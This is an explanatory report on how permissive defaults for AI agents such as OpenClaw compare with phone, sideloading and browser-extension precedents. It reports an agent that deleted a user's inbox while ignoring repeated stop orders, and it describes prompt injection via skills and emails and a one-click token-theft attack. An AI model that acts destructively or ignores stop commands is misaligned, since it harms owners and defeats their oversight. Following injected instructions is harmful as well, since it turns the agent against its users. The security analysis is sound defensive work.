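HTC had shipped about 25 million phones the year before, so a few hundred comments came from a tiny share of its customers. But the customers who cared about bootloaders were organized, easy to find and likely to advise friends on which phone to buy. HTC had little evidence about what its other customers wanted, and most of them had probably never heard of a bootloader.

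The protest led HTC to offer an official way to unlock its phones, but the offer was narrower than promised. In August 2011, *HTC Explains Process for Unlocking Bootloaders* (Zeman, 2011) reported that the company would continue to ship phones locked, for security reasons. Owners who wanted to unlock them could register on HTC's website, accept that they might lose some or all of their warranty, and use a tool that HTC provided.

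This outcome is a problem for the claim that demand leads to weaker defaults. HTC's chief executive publicly agreed with the protesters, yet the company satisfied them without changing the default. OpenClaw's developers could have done the same in March 2026, when new users complained about missing file tools, but they changed the default instead.

### Android makes modification harder

Over the following years, modifying an Android phone's software became less attractive even where the maker allowed it. Android Pay, Google's payment app, didn't work on rooted phones when it launched in 2015. Google also offers other developers a service, now called Play Integrity, that checks whether a phone appears to be running approved software. Many banking apps don't work on phones that fail this check. Banks may have to refund stolen money, so they have good reason to be strict even if the phone's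 owner objects.

Such checks can penalize safe changes along with dangerous ones. Some apps reject GrapheneOS, a version of Android with stricter security and privacy protections than an ordinary phone has, because Google hasn't certified it. Its users unlock the bootloader to install it, so people who unlock their phones don't always want fewer limits.

Phone makers also stopped letting owners unlock the bootloader. Huawei stopped issuing unlock codes in 2018, LG closed its unlocking site at the end of 2021, and Asus removed its tool in 2023. Samsung had long blocked unlocking on its American phones, and in 2025 its One UI 8 software extended the block to other countries. According to Android Authority's *Samsung may be killing bootloader unlocking on all phones* (2025), a contributor to a developers' forum found that Samsung had probably removed the underlying code as well as the unlocking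 switch in the phone's settings.

In July 2026, OnePlus tightened its rules for unlocking the bootloader on phones running newer versions of its ColorOS software. *一加调整深度测试 Bootloader 解锁申请条件* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that applicants now need an account at least 60 days old, must verify their real identity with a face check, and may unlock no more than four devices a year. Few people own four phones, so the limit looks aimed at resellers who unlock phones in bulk.

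A shrinking group of users could explain some of these withdrawals, because an option that few people use may not be worth its support costs. Fraud and security rules could explain others. None of the withdrawals suggests that demand builds up until companies lift the restrictions.

Google's Pixels remained an exception in late 2026 because owners could still unlock their bootloaders, though this may not last. The GrapheneOS team alleged that Google was threatening phone makers who might work with the project, and suggested that Google could start locking Pixel bootloaders too (Simons, 2026, *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*). Motorola, a GrapheneOS partner, is preparing a phone that runs the system.

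### Google's exception for experienced users

Sideloading, or installing apps from outside Google's store, affects more people than rooting does. In August 2025, Google announced a plan to restrict it by requiring all apps on certified Android phones (those that ship with Google's own apps), including sideloaded ones, to come from developers who had verified their identity.

Google's main argument was about fraud. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2025) describes a common scam in Southeast Asia in which a caller claims the victim's bank account is in danger and talks them through installing a "verification app". The app then captures the login codes the bank sends. Warnings don't help much because the caller tells the victim to ignore them.

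Google announced in the same post that it would build an exception for people willing to accept the risk. According to *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), the user confirms that nobody is coaching them and restarts the phone, which cuts off any call or remote connection. After waiting a day, they confirm the choice and can then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. *Google adds 24-hour Android sideloading process for unverified apps* (Constantinescu, 2026) called this a softening of Google's position and attributed it to criticism from developers, advocacy groups and experienced users.

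Many of those users remained unhappy. *Take a look* (Simons, 2026) reports that people complained about the delay when the process began to reach phones in August 2026, and a reader poll earlier that year had also found widespread opposition. Google went ahead, and the verification rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on September 30, starting with apps from participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*).

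*Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will begin extending the rules worldwide in January 2027 and is keeping the exception. Google had also raised the limit for students and hobbyists sharing an app without an identity check from 20 devices to 50.

Google says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs. That figure can make the opposition look smaller than it is, because it measures installs rather than people. If every owner had 100 apps and one of them came from an unregistered developer, unregistered apps would make up only 1% of installs, but the registration rule would affect every owner.

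Like HTC's unlocking tool, the exception gave vocal users a way around the restrictions while the default became or stayed strict. Google also designed the delay so that experienced users wait one day, only once, while scams that depend on urgency are disrupted. Agent developers could require a similar delay before a no-approval mode turns on. At present, users can usually turn one on in seconds, perhaps when they are most annoyed by prompts.

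### Which agent developers resemble Apple

Apple could resist demand partly because it controlled the hardware. Users had to exploit a security flaw to remove its limits, and Apple could fix the flaw. An OpenClaw owner can remove the approval rule without exploiting a flaw, because the rule is an ordinary setting and the code is public.

The App Store also gave Apple a financial reason to keep its limits. Agent developers earn money mostly from subscriptions or metered use, and approval prompts don't increase either. Their users are also more impatient with limits. Perhaps one iPhone owner in ten had ever installed Cydia, while about half of Claude Code's command-line users had let some shell commands run without approval. Agent users can also leave more easily, because changing phones costs hundreds of dollars, while changing agents may take an evening. An agent company would therefore probably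 resist user pressure less firmly than Apple did.

| Agent | Who can remove the limits | Closest match among phone makers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's dots | OpenAI, which runs them on its own computers | Apple |
| Claude Code and Codex | The user, through an option the company provides | HTC after August 2011 |
| Instinct | Its maker, Spear Street | None: it has Apple's control without an established mass market to protect |
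| OpenClaw and Paperclip | Anyone who can edit a setting or the code | CyanogenMod |

OpenAI resembles Apple most closely in its consumer products. It serves a mass market and can add a feature, such as signing in to websites, while keeping control of the approval rules. Its dots gained access during 2026 much as iPhones gained keyboards. Anthropic is in a similar position with its consumer apps. With their coding agents, both companies are more like HTC, because they discourage the no-approval option but supply it themselves.

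CyanogenMod is a better guide to OpenClaw than any phone maker. It was a free, open-source version of Android that volunteers built and enthusiasts installed on unlocked phones. Its developers had no hardware to control and no store income to protect, and their users were the people who wanted root access. For years CyanogenMod shipped with root access on. In 2012, when it was on more than a million devices, its developers turned root access off by default in version 9. They considered the old default a serious security hole at that scale, but they let users turn root access back on for apps, a connected computer or both.

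A volunteer project can tighten its defaults even when its users want broad powers. CyanogenMod's developers did this as the project grew, and users could still get those powers by changing a setting. OpenClaw's developers said in May 2026 that they would consider making automated review the default for commands, and they could likewise let users turn it off.

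## Browser extensions: broad access first, limits later

Browser extensions are small programs that people add to a browser to block ads, check spelling or fill in passwords. Browser makers first gave them very broad access, then spent years taking some of it back after many millions of people had come to depend on it. Most personal agents also started with broad access, so extensions are a closer precedent for them than Apple's phone, which started locked and gained features later.

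### What the warning covers

Every extension comes with a manifest, a file in which the developer requests permissions and access to websites. If the developer requests access to all websites, Chrome warns the user before installation that the extension can "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit", according to Google's documentation.

The warning is literally true because an extension works on a page after the browser has decrypted it, so a secure connection doesn't hide anything on the page from the extension. The extension could read a bank balance, copy a password as the user types it or change the account number in a payment form. If it also has permission to read cookies, the small files that keep people logged in, it doesn't need the password. Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions*, built a test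 extension that copied the cookies for their test accounts on sites such as Google, Amazon and Facebook. They loaded the cookies into a different browser and got into the accounts without logging in.

Traditionally, users had to accept every permission an extension requested or not install it, and the access lasted until they removed the extension. Narrower access can be granted per site or per click. A translation extension with per-site access might work only on a foreign newspaper's website, while one with per-click access can read only the page that is open when the user clicks its button. Per-click access suits a translator well, but not an ad blocker, which has to act on every page before the user does anything.

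### How many extensions ask for everything

Estimates of how many extensions have broad access vary with the method. Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes searched the manifests of 156,783 Chrome and Firefox extensions in March 2024 for text requesting broad website access and found it in 35.2% of them. This figure is probably too high, because the same text can appear in parts of a manifest that don't let the extension read pages. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) reports that 12,576 of 101,414 Chrome extensions collected in 2022, or about 12%, could run scripts on any page.

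Broad access is much more common among popular extensions. *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested access to all websites. *Why Your Browser Extensions Could Be a Privacy Nightmare* (Kantra, 2025) reports that 86% of Chrome's top 100 extensions requested permissions that the news site Cybernews rated as high-risk.

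It is harder to measure how many extensions need the permissions they request. Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues downloaded 136,018 Chrome extensions in December 2019 for *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?* (2022) and compared the permissions they requested with the functions in their code. In 59.2% of the extensions, at least one permission appeared unused. Of the 18,991 extensions that requested access to cookies, 12,174 never used it. The comparison leaves out website access, and a scan can miss code that developers have disguised, so the researchers call these extensions only "potentially" over-privileged.

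Some developers request more permissions than they need because they are confused about what each one does. Many request the "tabs" permission, although most of the functions for handling tabs don't require it. *I have no idea how to make it safer*, an interview study of 21 extension developers, found that participants often recognized the risks but lacked the knowledge and incentives to reduce them.

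Chrome's rules also give developers a reason to request more access than they need. If an update needs a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome turns the extension off until the user accepts. A developer who might need more access next year can avoid losing users by requesting it at launch.

### What people think they agreed to

Kariryaa and colleagues surveyed 353 extension users, 85% of whom had an ad blocker. Only about one in ten knew that an ad blocker can read their passwords, while 40% believed it couldn't and the rest didn't know. The participants were young and well educated, and many had studied computing, so the general public probably knows less.

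More than half of the same people said that *an extension* could read usernames and passwords and send them to an outside server. They seem to have judged each extension by its purpose, assuming that a password manager could read passwords but an ad blocker could only block ads. The popularity of ad blockers therefore doesn't show that people are happy to share their passwords with the makers.

Permission warnings only slightly improved participants' understanding of what an extension could do. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average score rose from 1.69 to 2.05 after they saw a warning. Chrome's short warning worked best. Safari's was the most explicit about passwords and credit cards, but participants who saw it did worst. One likely reason is that it mentioned only reading data, while four of the five test questions were about an extension changing or blocking something.

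People can narrow an extension's access after installing it, but *Browser Extensions*, a glossary entry on the training site CyberDefenders, claims that almost nobody does. It gives no figure, but the claim fits what is known about defaults in general.

### Firefox and Chrome narrow the access

Firefox's original add-ons had the same powers as the browser, so a download manager could also read any file on the user's disk. Chrome's extension system, introduced in 2009, ran extensions in a sandbox and limited them to the permissions in their manifests. Its designers assumed that extension developers were honest but made mistakes. They therefore concentrated on stopping malicious websites from taking over a good extension, which does little against an extension whose owner is malicious.

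In November 2017, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, stopped supporting the old add-ons and moved to an add-on interface much like Chrome's. It did this partly for security, but also because the old add-ons reached so deep into Firefox's code that Mozilla couldn't improve the browser without breaking them. Some popular ones had no equivalent under the new system, including Classic Theme Restorer, which brought back Firefox's earlier design. Pale Moon and Waterfox, two browsers built from Firefox's code, kept supporting the old add-ons.

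In October 2018, Chrome began letting users restrict an extension to chosen sites or have it run only when they clicked it. The default stayed the same, so an extension that requested access to all sites still got it at installation.

Mozilla later tried a stricter default. From January 2023, Firefox users had to grant website access separately after installing an extension in the newest format. In June 2024, Mozilla went back to granting it at installation. An extension looks broken if it does nothing until the user finds the right menu, just as OpenClaw looked broken in March 2026 without its file tools.

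### The dispute over Manifest V3

In late 2018, Google proposed Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions. The most controversial change affected ad blockers. Previously, Chrome held each request for an image, script or page while the extension's code examined it and decided whether to block it. Under Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance, such as "block everything from this advertising server", and Chrome applies them. An extension can therefore block ads without seeing which pages the user visits.

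Manifest V3 also banned code that an extension downloads after installation, so that reviewers could see everything it would run. In *Manifest V2 phase-out begins*, Google said it wanted to protect existing functions while improving security, privacy and performance.

Raymond Hill, the developer of the ad blocker uBlock Origin, warned in January 2019 that the change could end his extension. Google had proposed a limit of 30,000 rules, too few for even one widely used list of ads to block. Fixed rules can't do everything an extension's own code can. Critics also pointed out that Google makes most of its money from advertising.

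The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the change would do little to stop malicious extensions, because most only need to watch traffic and Manifest V3 still allowed that. Tests by Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes support this objection. Their Manifest V3 extension could no longer alter requests but could still steal cookies. The ban on downloaded code is the stronger part of Google's case, because without it an extension could pass review and then download harmful code.

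Google made concessions. It guaranteed each extension 30,000 rules and let extensions share a pool of 300,000 more. It also postponed switching off the old format, which it had planned for January 2023, and resumed the process only in November 2023, after further changes for developers. By then, the chief technology officer of the ad-blocking company AdGuard was willing to endorse the new system in Google's *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3*.

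*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared old and new versions of four popular ad blockers and found no statistically significant loss of effectiveness, contrary to the worst fears about ad blocking. But Hill offered a simpler version of uBlock Origin, uBlock Origin Lite, instead of converting the original, so users who relied on the original's finer controls had to do without them or leave Chrome.

Many tried to keep the old extension running. The table, based mainly on Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, shows how long they could.

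| Date | What Google did | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Began disabling old-format extensions | Turn them back on |
| March 2025 | Finished disabling them for all users | Turn them back on |
| July 2025 | Removed the option to turn them back on | Use hidden switches |
| June 2026 | Began removing the hidden switches | Stay on an old version of Chrome |
| August 31, 2026 | Removed the remaining ones from its store | Keep installed copies on Chrome 138 or earlier, without updates |

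Others moved to Firefox, which still lets extensions block requests with their own code. The number of people who switched browsers isn't known, but it was too small to make Google back down.

User resistance delayed the change by more than two years and got ad blockers better terms, but it didn't preserve the broader access, even as an option. Google was stricter here than with Android sideloading, where it kept an exception for experienced users. One explanation is that most people who installed an ad blocker wanted fewer ads and didn't care how it worked, so once the new versions blocked ads well enough, only a minority still had a reason to object.

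### When an extension changes hands

Extensions update automatically and keep their permissions when they change hands, so a new owner can get access that users granted to someone else. The Great Suspender, which saved memory by pausing unused tabs, had more than two million users when its developer sold it in June 2020. The new owner added code that could download and run further instructions from outside servers. Users saw no new warning, because the extension already had the access its new owner needed. Google removed it as malware in February 2021.

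Developers get many such offers. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the company Infatica paid extension makers to include its code, which let Infatica's clients route their traffic through more than 10 million browsers. A free extension may earn its developer nothing, but it becomes valuable to a buyer if it has many users and broad permissions. Requesting unnecessary access therefore raises the extension's price, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

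Attackers can also take over an extension without paying. In December 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, received an email that appeared to come from Google and threatened to remove the company's extension from the store. The employee followed the link and approved an application's request for access on a consent screen, just as people approve extension warnings. This let the attackers publish their own version of the extension, which reached users through an ordinary update and remained available for about a day. The extension had around 400,000 users, and *Beware EviLLM* (2026) puts the total across all extensions compromised in the same campaign at 2.6 million.

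Manifest V3 hasn't ended these problems. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*, reported a campaign with 13.4 million installs on October 30, 2026, two months after Google removed the last old-format extensions from its store. The campaign's operators made money by routing people's searches through their own servers. An extension can redirect searches with fairly modest permissions, so the campaign is better evidence of weak store review than of the danger of access to all websites.

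A smaller campaign did more serious damage. Zanki's *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (2026) described extensions that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. They affected 80,000 users, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026).

Fass (2026), a security researcher, counts about 200,000 Chrome extensions with almost two billion active users in total, though she must be counting many people more than once. The search campaign's 13.4 million installs are about 0.7% of that total. Any one extension is unlikely to be hijacked, which helps explain why users accept the warning and keep the extension for years.

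### The same bargain with agent skills

A *skill* is an add-on for an AI agent, made up of written instructions and sometimes scripts, which the agent loads when a task needs them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, studied 31,132 skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code began supporting them. They compare these marketplaces to early extension stores, which grew quickly and treated security as secondary.

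Some skill developers, like some extension developers, request more access than they need. In a sample of 1,218 skills, the researchers found 94 that requested far more access than their stated purpose required. They deliberately oversampled rarer problems, so these figures can't be used to calculate a rate for all skills. A skill may also have little reason to request any access, because its scripts run with the agent's existing permissions.

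Users also accept skills much as they accept extensions. Once someone approves a skill, it can read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. Liu and colleagues call the difference between what users think they approved and what the skill can do the "consent gap". The 40% of survey participants who thought an ad blocker couldn't read their passwords had the same kind of misunderstanding.

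The history of extensions also suggests that platforms narrow access only after harm occurs, and against resistance. In 2017, attackers hijacked eight extensions with a combined total of more than 4.8 million users and used them to steal logins. Google announced its per-site controls and Manifest V3 the following year. But harm can't have been the only cause, because Mozilla also wanted to rebuild Firefox. Agent developers may also move faster, since OpenClaw began to block risky plugin installations within about six months of its release.

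The comparison is weaker when it comes to what an add-on does with its access.

| | Browser extension | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Code | Instructions only in 88.5% of cases; instructions and scripts in the rest |
| Where it runs | In the browser's sandbox | Wherever the agent runs, with the agent's permissions |
| Review before publication | Moderate, according to Liu and colleagues | Minimal, as of December 2025 |
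| What determines its next action | Code that its developer wrote | The agent's model, which interprets the instructions |

An extension's code determines in advance what it will do with a page. A legitimate ad blocker won't start forwarding email because a web page contains an instruction to do so. An agent might, because it decides how to use its access while it runs, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. Extensions become dangerous mainly through a malicious owner or a programming mistake, whereas an agent can misuse broad access even if its developer and user are honest and none of its loaded skills is malicious.

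This also makes the browser makers' remedies harder to copy for agents. Banning downloaded code lets reviewers read everything an extension will run, but reading a skill's instructions doesn't show them how a model will apply those instructions to next week's email. Chrome can use a fixed list to block ads without showing the extension any traffic, but an agent usually has to read a message to decide what to do with it.

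Per-click access is easier to adapt. A user's request could serve as the click, giving the agent access to the mailbox only until the task is done. The agent could still make mistakes during the task, but a hijacked skill could not open the mailbox afterward. Per-click access would be less useful to people who want their agents to work overnight, when nobody is there to click.

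## What pushes defaults back towards caution

Browser makers took years to narrow what extensions could do, but OpenClaw's users had a deleted inbox, a serious security flaw and hundreds of malicious add-ons to worry about within about four months of its release. Employers, competitors, model suppliers and governments have since added to the pressure for caution. This pressure has changed people's opinion of personal agents more than it has changed the default settings.

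### A bad February for OpenClaw

In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) describes as the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until told. The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compact the conversation, shortening the earlier part so that the model could keep going. By Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the agent lost the instruction to wait during the compaction.

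The agent then started emptying the inbox. Yue's screenshot shows three orders to stop within about two minutes, while the agent kept running commands. One command included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

An approval rule enforced by the software would have survived the compaction, because it doesn't depend on what is in the model's context. The case was therefore a good argument for real approval prompts, and it drew enough attention that Fortune (2026) called Yue the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. It may have influenced the brief messaging-only default in March, but in April OpenClaw's developers stopped requiring approval for commands.

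The security flaw, CVE-2026-25253, led to a more durable change. OpenClaw's owner can manage the agent from a web page, which accepted the gateway's address from whatever link had opened it. OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) explains the attack. The owner clicks a link containing the address of the attacker's server, and the page connects there and sends the owner's access token. The attacker uses the token to log in to the real gateway, change its sandbox and tool rules, and run commands. Keeping the gateway off the internet didn't prevent this, because the owner's browser made the connection.

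OpenClaw version 2026.1.29 fixed this by requiring the owner to confirm any new gateway address. According to SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover*, later updates added automatic checks on where a connection comes from. It made sense to add the confirmation prompt first because it was quick, and the automatic checks later because a prompt depends on someone reading it. Both changes made OpenClaw stricter for everyone without reducing what the agent could do for its owner, so people who wanted a powerful agent had no reason to object.

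Harm had its clearest effect on the skills in OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, reports that the firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on February 1 and 824 by February 16. Some posed as YouTube downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed a program that steals data from Macs. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, analyzed more than 3,016 skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds, though it noted that many were just carelessly written.

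OpenClaw then had VirusTotal scan every skill on ClawHub. The marketplace automatically approves skills the scan finds harmless, keeps suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. The developers cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can contain no malware and still tell an agent to do harm in ordinary sentences. That is a large gap, given that 88.5% of the skills Liu and colleagues studied contained only instructions.

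OpenClaw's installer began to block flagged plugins at the end of March. Before then, it could install a plugin even if the security scan had failed, according to OSV's *Fail-Open Security Scan Bypass in Plugin Installation* (2026). Owners can still override the block with `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` (OpenClaw, 2026). Like the pairing rule, the block takes owners little time, which probably explains why it lasted when the messaging-only default did not.

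### Did users leave?

OpenClaw had 247,000 GitHub stars on March 2, according to *OpenClaw Rise and Fall*, a post on a personal technology blog. By May 21 it had 373,616, according to the same blog's *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* (2026). People seldom remove stars, so the total can't show whether anyone stopped using the software. The growth rate is more informative, and it fell from about 40,000 new stars a week in early February to 1,700 in May.

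The timing leaves it unclear whether the security news caused the slowdown. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) puts the peak of interest in March, a month after the worst of the news. The blog dates the peak in searches to mid-March in one post and to late January in the other. Only the January date would fit a decline caused by the incidents.

The most popular user complaints in *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* are about updates that break things, agents that forget instructions, and a difficult setup. None of these is about agents having too much power, although a forgotten instruction led to Yue's loss.

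### Company buyers

Companies reacted more strongly. Writing for the project in September, Lin (2026) said in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that IT departments in most organizations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Lin gave no figures and was introducing a product for those organizations, but the claim fits the advice companies were getting. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* recommended a very conservative policy, which called for separate devices and accounts for any trial, and for human approval before an agent sends external email or deletes data.

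Bans don't stop everyone. Forrester warned that power users "will experiment no matter what you say" and suggested giving them a safe way to do it. In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still treated OpenClaw as a security problem for companies.

OpenClaw's developers responded mainly by building a separate product, OpenClaw Enterprise, which is meant to let organizations manage agents centrally. It was still in development when Lin announced it. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, became a founding member of the OpenClaw Foundation in July to help make the agent suitable for them. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, added role-based permissions and better auditing, but TechSpot noted that its sandbox was still off by default. According to OpenClaw, the stricter setup for companies "requires explicit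 configuration".

So pressure from companies mostly produced stricter options, and an individual who installed OpenClaw at home kept the loose defaults for commands.

A few protections in version 2.0 did reach everyone. When the software asks for passwords and keys, it now hides them from the chat history and the model. It also refuses to complete a network installation that would let outsiders reach OpenClaw without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that 135,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to the internet in early 2026. Those exposures could have prompted the refusal without any demand from companies.

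Business customers had a more direct effect on Anthropic, which delayed their switch to automated review by about six weeks. Most still ended up with the same default. OpenAI enabled dots for its Enterprise customers without a delay. Large customers evidently care a great deal about who controls a setting, but they don't always start with a stricter one.

### Safer rivals

Users who wanted an agent with firmer limits could have switched to one. IMDA mentions NemoClaw, Nvidia's hardened version of OpenClaw, as a more secure choice. NanoClaw runs its agents in isolated containers, and IronClaw restricts what individual tools can reach. The table compares these three with OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, whose default setup is also permissive. The later figures come from ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026) and OpenAlternative's *NemoClaw*.

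| Agent | Limits by default | GitHub stars, May 21 | GitHub stars, fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Loose | 373,616 | About 389,000 |
| Hermes Agent | Loose | 160,175 | About 243,000 |
| NanoClaw | Stricter | 29,143 | Not known |
| NemoClaw | Stricter | 20,571 | 22,679 |
| IronClaw | Stricter | 12,305 | Not known |

In May, the three stricter agents together had about 17 stars for every 100 of OpenClaw's. Over the following months, NemoClaw grew by about 10%, faster than OpenClaw's 4%, but Hermes grew by about 52%. So OpenClaw lost attention to another permissive agent, which appealed to users because it remembered past work and wrote its own skills. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports that in May Hermes also overtook OpenClaw in daily token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives agents access to many models.

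This is a poor test of whether people will accept limits, though. The stricter agents are less well known, and NemoClaw, a set of designs for running other agents under restrictions, takes more work to set up than OpenClaw alone. Someone who runs OpenClaw inside NemoClaw may also appear in the usage figures as an OpenClaw user. A better test would offer the same agent with and without limits, at the same price and equally easy to set up.

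Commercial assistants come closer to that. In its coverage of version 2.0, TechSpot claimed that most people had moved on to agents inside apps they already pay for, and that these do 80% of what OpenClaw does. It cited no data. But if the claim is even roughly right, many people accept approval prompts and restricted tools in a convenient product, even though they don't seek them out.

Competition can also lead developers to tighten a default without advertising the limits. The May release that sped up Hermes's growth included eight urgent security fixes and turned on redaction by default, which blanks out sensitive details. Like the block on flagged plugins, redaction works without any action from the user.

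### Operating systems and model suppliers

An operating system can restrict an agent regardless of the agent's own settings. Since 2019, macOS has required programs to get the user's consent before reading the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder, so an OpenClaw owner may see a macOS prompt even when OpenClaw shows none. But commands run in a terminal use the terminal's permissions, so an owner who has given the terminal full disk access has also given it to any agent started there. These controls also wouldn't have helped Yue if the mail was on Google's servers.

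In late 2025, Microsoft began testing a Windows feature that gives agents their own accounts with limited access to the user's files. It was off by default, and an administrator had to turn it on. Agents that use it are much more restricted than OpenClaw, which IMDA says inherits all the privileges of the person who installs it. But the protection applies only to agents built to use the feature. An agent that someone starts normally from the command line still runs under that person's account.

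Model suppliers have a different kind of power, since most personal agents stop working without a model. Many people used to run OpenClaw on a flat-rate Claude subscription by copying the subscription's login token and disguising OpenClaw's requests as Claude Code's. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall* reports that Anthropic cut this off on April 4, after which the extra cost of a task went from zero to between roughly $0.50 and $2. On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that its subscribers could use their plans with OpenClaw.

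OpenClaw's defaults changed several times between February and April. The blog says the software didn't change in that period, and partly for that reason it attributes the fall in interest to the loss of cheap computing. Price may still be the main reason, since the fall in the blog's search data closely followed the cutoff.

As the post describes them, neither company's terms concerned permissions. Anthropic objected to the strain on its systems and to a use its terms had never allowed. The cutoff may have made caution more expensive, because automated review requires extra model calls, which add to the bill under metered pricing. A supplier that insisted on safer defaults would also risk losing customers to a rival that didn't, as long as owners can switch models in the settings.

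### Advice, law in force and proposals

Governments have mostly given advice so far. In its case study, published on May 14, 2026, IMDA calls OpenClaw's configuration "permissive by default" and tells users to tighten it. It advises them to keep the agent off devices that hold sensitive data, give it its own accounts, and have the software enforce approval for irreversible actions, because a model may "forget" a written instruction. IMDA also suggests asking the agent to clean up a folder and checking that it shows a preview and waits, a test that closely fits Yue's case.

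The advice is addressed to users and has no legal force over OpenClaw's developers, and nothing links their later tightening to it.

China also published security guidance for users, cloud providers and developers in March. Bloomberg reported that month that Chinese authorities had warned state agencies and state-run companies, including large banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Like a company ban, such a restriction reduces the number of users in certain workplaces but doesn't change the default for everyone else.

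Law could do more, but the relevant rules are either very new, not yet binding or only proposed.

| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | Effect on defaults | Free open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | In force, but the duty on defaults applies from December 11, 2027 | Requires a secure default configuration | Exempt if non-commercial; lighter duties for some foundations |
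| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Indirect: manufacturers pay for damage from defects | Exempt if non-commercial |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Indirect: developers would pay for some harm to third parties | Depends on the final text |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of the three that addresses defaults directly. Authorities will be able to fine a manufacturer that breaks its main security requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act doesn't settle whether an agent that runs commands without approval is secure by default. A regulator could reasonably conclude that it isn't, since a hostile email might make it run harmful code. A simple mistake like the one in Yue's inbox would be weaker grounds for that conclusion, because the act concerns cybersecurity. A manufacturer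 might also comply by adding a sandbox or an automated reviewer, without bringing back approval prompts.

The act exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially. An organization that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use counts as a "steward", which must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators but doesn't face fines. The OpenClaw Foundation may well be a steward. A company that sells a product based on OpenClaw would have the full set of duties. The act could therefore leave the free version's defaults as permissive as they are now while making commercial versions more restrictive, much the same split that company buyers have produced.

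The Product Liability Directive, which takes effect through national laws, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by a defective product even if they weren't careless, and it treats software as a product. If a defect in a commercial agent destroyed a family's photos, the family could claim the cost of restoring them. The directive excludes the loss of data used for work, leaks of private information and purely financial losses, so it doesn't cover much of the harm a personal agent might cause.

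Even so, under the directive, the manufacturer of a commercial product can't escape this liability with a disclaimer, a point that open-source licenses leave unsettled. A court may award less to an owner whose carelessness contributed to the loss. But if a defective agent destroys someone else's files, the owner's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes that person. In the earlier model, this means the developer's share of the harm rises most where the victim never chose the setting.

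The SAFE AI Act would go further by making AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Congress hasn't passed it, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the final text held a model's developer responsible for what someone else's agent did with it, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a new reason to care about OpenClaw's defaults.

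### May adults choose the risk?

Some people don't want developers or governments to push defaults toward caution. People often take risks with their own property, and running an agent on their own computer and files looks like the same kind of choice. The owner also knows things about the computer that the developer can't. A command that would be reckless on one laptop may be harmless on another that holds only test data and a backup.

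Risk is also hard to separate from what people want the agent for. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who later became OpenClaw's lead security adviser, told The Register that agents have to cross security boundaries to be worth having. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer similarly told Fortune (2026) that more access makes agents more fun and interesting, but also more dangerous. On this view, a developer who removes the danger also removes much of the product's value, and users should decide whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

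There is also a practical argument, with better evidence, that strict defaults can backfire. Users who tire of prompts can end up with less protection than a moderate default would have given them, as nearly happened at the payroll company Gusto. If people react this way, a developer that requires a prompt for every command protects its own reputation more than its users.

The argument from choice supports offering the option of an unrestricted agent, since it is hard to see why a developer should stop an informed adult from running one on a spare machine with nothing private on it. But it does little to justify making that option the default, because a default affects the people who haven't chosen. IMDA likewise writes that accepting these risks should be intentional and "not the result of default configurations that were overlooked".

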